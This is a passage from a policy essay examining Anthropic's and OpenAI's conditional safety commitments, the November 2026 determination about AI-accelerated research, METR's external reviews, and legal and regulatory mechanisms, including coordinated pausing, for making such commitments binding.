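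By that account, Anthropic complied with the wording of its policy. But the exception applied when rivals did not pause, which is when pausing would hurt the company most, so the promise was always weaker than it appeared.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The February version set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July version instead compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. That threshold is probably harder to meet, but the July version also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, which makes the threshold easier to meet. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a weaker commitment unless the company explains each change. Even with Anthropic's published list of changes,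 it is hard to say whether the new threshold made the policy stricter.

### If a rival does not stop

Anthropic argues that its promises should be conditional because one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. It said in February that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic promises in its policy to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a competitor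 with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause, which it had not said in February.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

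These clauses address a real problem. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, one company's strict safeguards will mostly send dangerous customers to that rival. But the clauses can lower standards step by step. Suppose testers get past a careful company's safeguards in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and past a careless rival's in 1 of 100. The careful company could relax its standard to 1 in 200 and still be stricter than its rival. A third company could then point to both to justify relaxing its own standard.

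A competitor clause is also a poor excuse for leaving a malfunctioning agent running, because a rival's faulty agent does not make the company's own any less harmful. A better clause would cover only misuse that is already easy with the rival's model, and would require approval from somebody who does not run the business. Anthropic partly does this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, to approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to proceed.

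### November 2026

Anthropic's revised policy faced its first serious test over the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 26 October, in documents for its stock market listing, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, as Zinner recounts, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

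For a company at this threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out plans but does not include a pause. Under these plans, Anthropic should carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It should test its models' behaviour systematically, and its own staff should become better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It should also publish its progress, subject to outside review.

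Anthropic could even argue that the review requirement does not apply to any existing model. A full external review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the same threshold. Anthropic had declared that its pace of progress met the threshold, but it had not named a model that did.

Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Almost three weeks later, Amodei announced the voluntary 14-day wait and training delay. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. In that case, the waits would add 84 days in total.

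METR had studied the acceleration with access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's central estimate was that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two falls well inside that range, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

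Anthropic and METR disagreed about the speedup. In August, Anthropic told the public that it was below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the same report that it could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

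The pace of progress may also be a late indicator, like a bank's capital. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Because computing power also drives progress, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where better methods depend equally on experiments and researchers' work, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

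By that reasoning, a company could set an earlier trigger at a threefold increase in researchers' output. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible. But researchers' output is hard to measure. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such speedups. An early trigger would therefore give false alarms, and should probably require extra review at first instead of a halt.

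### Making a commitment hold

To ensure that the imaginary developer keeps its promise, either breaking it must cost the developer more than $3 billion or someone else must control the decision to halt. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to ensure this alone.

Another approach is to hold a manager personally accountable for the decision. Since 2016, senior managers at UK banks have each had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban those who do not take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their area. In 2023, regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer over the bank's failed migration five years earlier. The amount was small for a bank but not for one person, and the threat of losing a career is probably more persuasive than the fine.

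Few AI developers have an executive role comparable to the one in the UK rules. Stelling and colleagues scored company policies on whether they include a dedicated executive risk officer, and most of the policies they examined got zero, though Anthropic's got 75%. No regulator approves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or can ban that person for a bad decision, so the role alone creates much less pressure than the UK rules do.

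Outside evaluators can expose a broken promise that the public would miss, but only if they can publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them.

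An evaluator may still soften its findings to keep its access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. One reader objected that a company could also leave the process without the public knowing, but a contract could require the evaluator to announce any withdrawal. Anthropic's policy already bars external reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

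A regulator can stop a company that will not stop itself, but it may choose not to. In the 1980s, regulators could have closed savings institutions but let them stay open. The European Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal has the same weakness, because the Commission can decide to wait. Legislators could add a deadline modelled on the 90-day rule. For example, the regulator would have to restrict a model, or publish its reasons for not doing so, within 30 days of the developer reporting that the model had crossed a serious threshold.

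Public disclosure is easier, and it works better when false statements have consequences. Anthropic announced the November determination in a securities filing, where investors can sue over misleading statements. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Disclosure would also be more useful if companies had to give notice before weakening a commitment. Anthropic can publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. If companies had to give 90 days' notice and keep applying the old rules to any model already in testing, it would be much harder to move a threshold just as a model reached it.

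None of these methods removes a company's fear that its rivals will continue while it stops. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to address this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, which pause similar work too. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. A law could also require them to pause.

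In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). By November Amodei considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

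Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to halt, because competitors that jointly hold back a product can harm customers in the same way a cartel does. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, September 2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Even if this suit fails, the risk of being sued gives a company's lawyers a reason to oppose joint pauses.

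Congress could exempt such agreements, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the leading companies' request for an exemption as a ruse. A broad exemption could let those companies delay products or shut out smaller rivals in the name of safety. A narrow one could cover only pauses that an independent auditor calls for after a failed test, set a fixed end date, and bar discussion of prices or customers. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July covers only sharing information about threats. A law that ordered every developer to pause after a failed test would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.
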